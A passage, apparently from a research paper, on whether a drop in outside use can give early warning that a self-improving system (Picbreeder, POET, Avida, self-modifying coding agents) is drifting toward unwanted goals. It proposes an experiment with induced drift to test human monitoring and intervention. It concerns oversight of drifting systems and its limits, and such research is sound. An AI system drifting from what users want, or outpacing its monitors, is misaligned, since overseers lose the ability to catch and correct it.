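None of the experiments with Picbreeder, POET, Avida or self-modifying coding agents has tested whether a drop in outside use can warn of drift early enough for people to respond. The estimates of detection and warning time above come from calculations for an invented system. There is also little evidence about intervention and repair. Pu and colleagues report that evaluations of systems that reuse their own improvement procedures focus more on gains in ability than on whether intervention works. They also cite another survey's finding that evidence of successful repair across later versions is limited.

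A researcher could test such a monitor by causing drift on purpose. Half of the runs would gradually begin to reward something users do not want, starting on a date unknown to the people watching, and the other half would continue as before. Using only the data available at the time, the watchers would decide when to slow, stop or restore the system. The researcher would then record how much the system had built by the time the watchers acted, how much of the damage they could reverse, and how many good lineages they cut off by mistake in the unchanged runs. If the monitor worked in about 90% of cases, it would take about 35 runs with drift to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points.

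The experiment could start small with the rebuilt Picbreeder, which makes only 2,000 images per run. Human visitors who had no part in the breeding could supply the outside use by choosing images for their own purposes. The experiment would have to run at several speeds, because a monitor that works when the system makes 200 images a month may fail when it makes 200 an hour and visitors still choose at the same rate.
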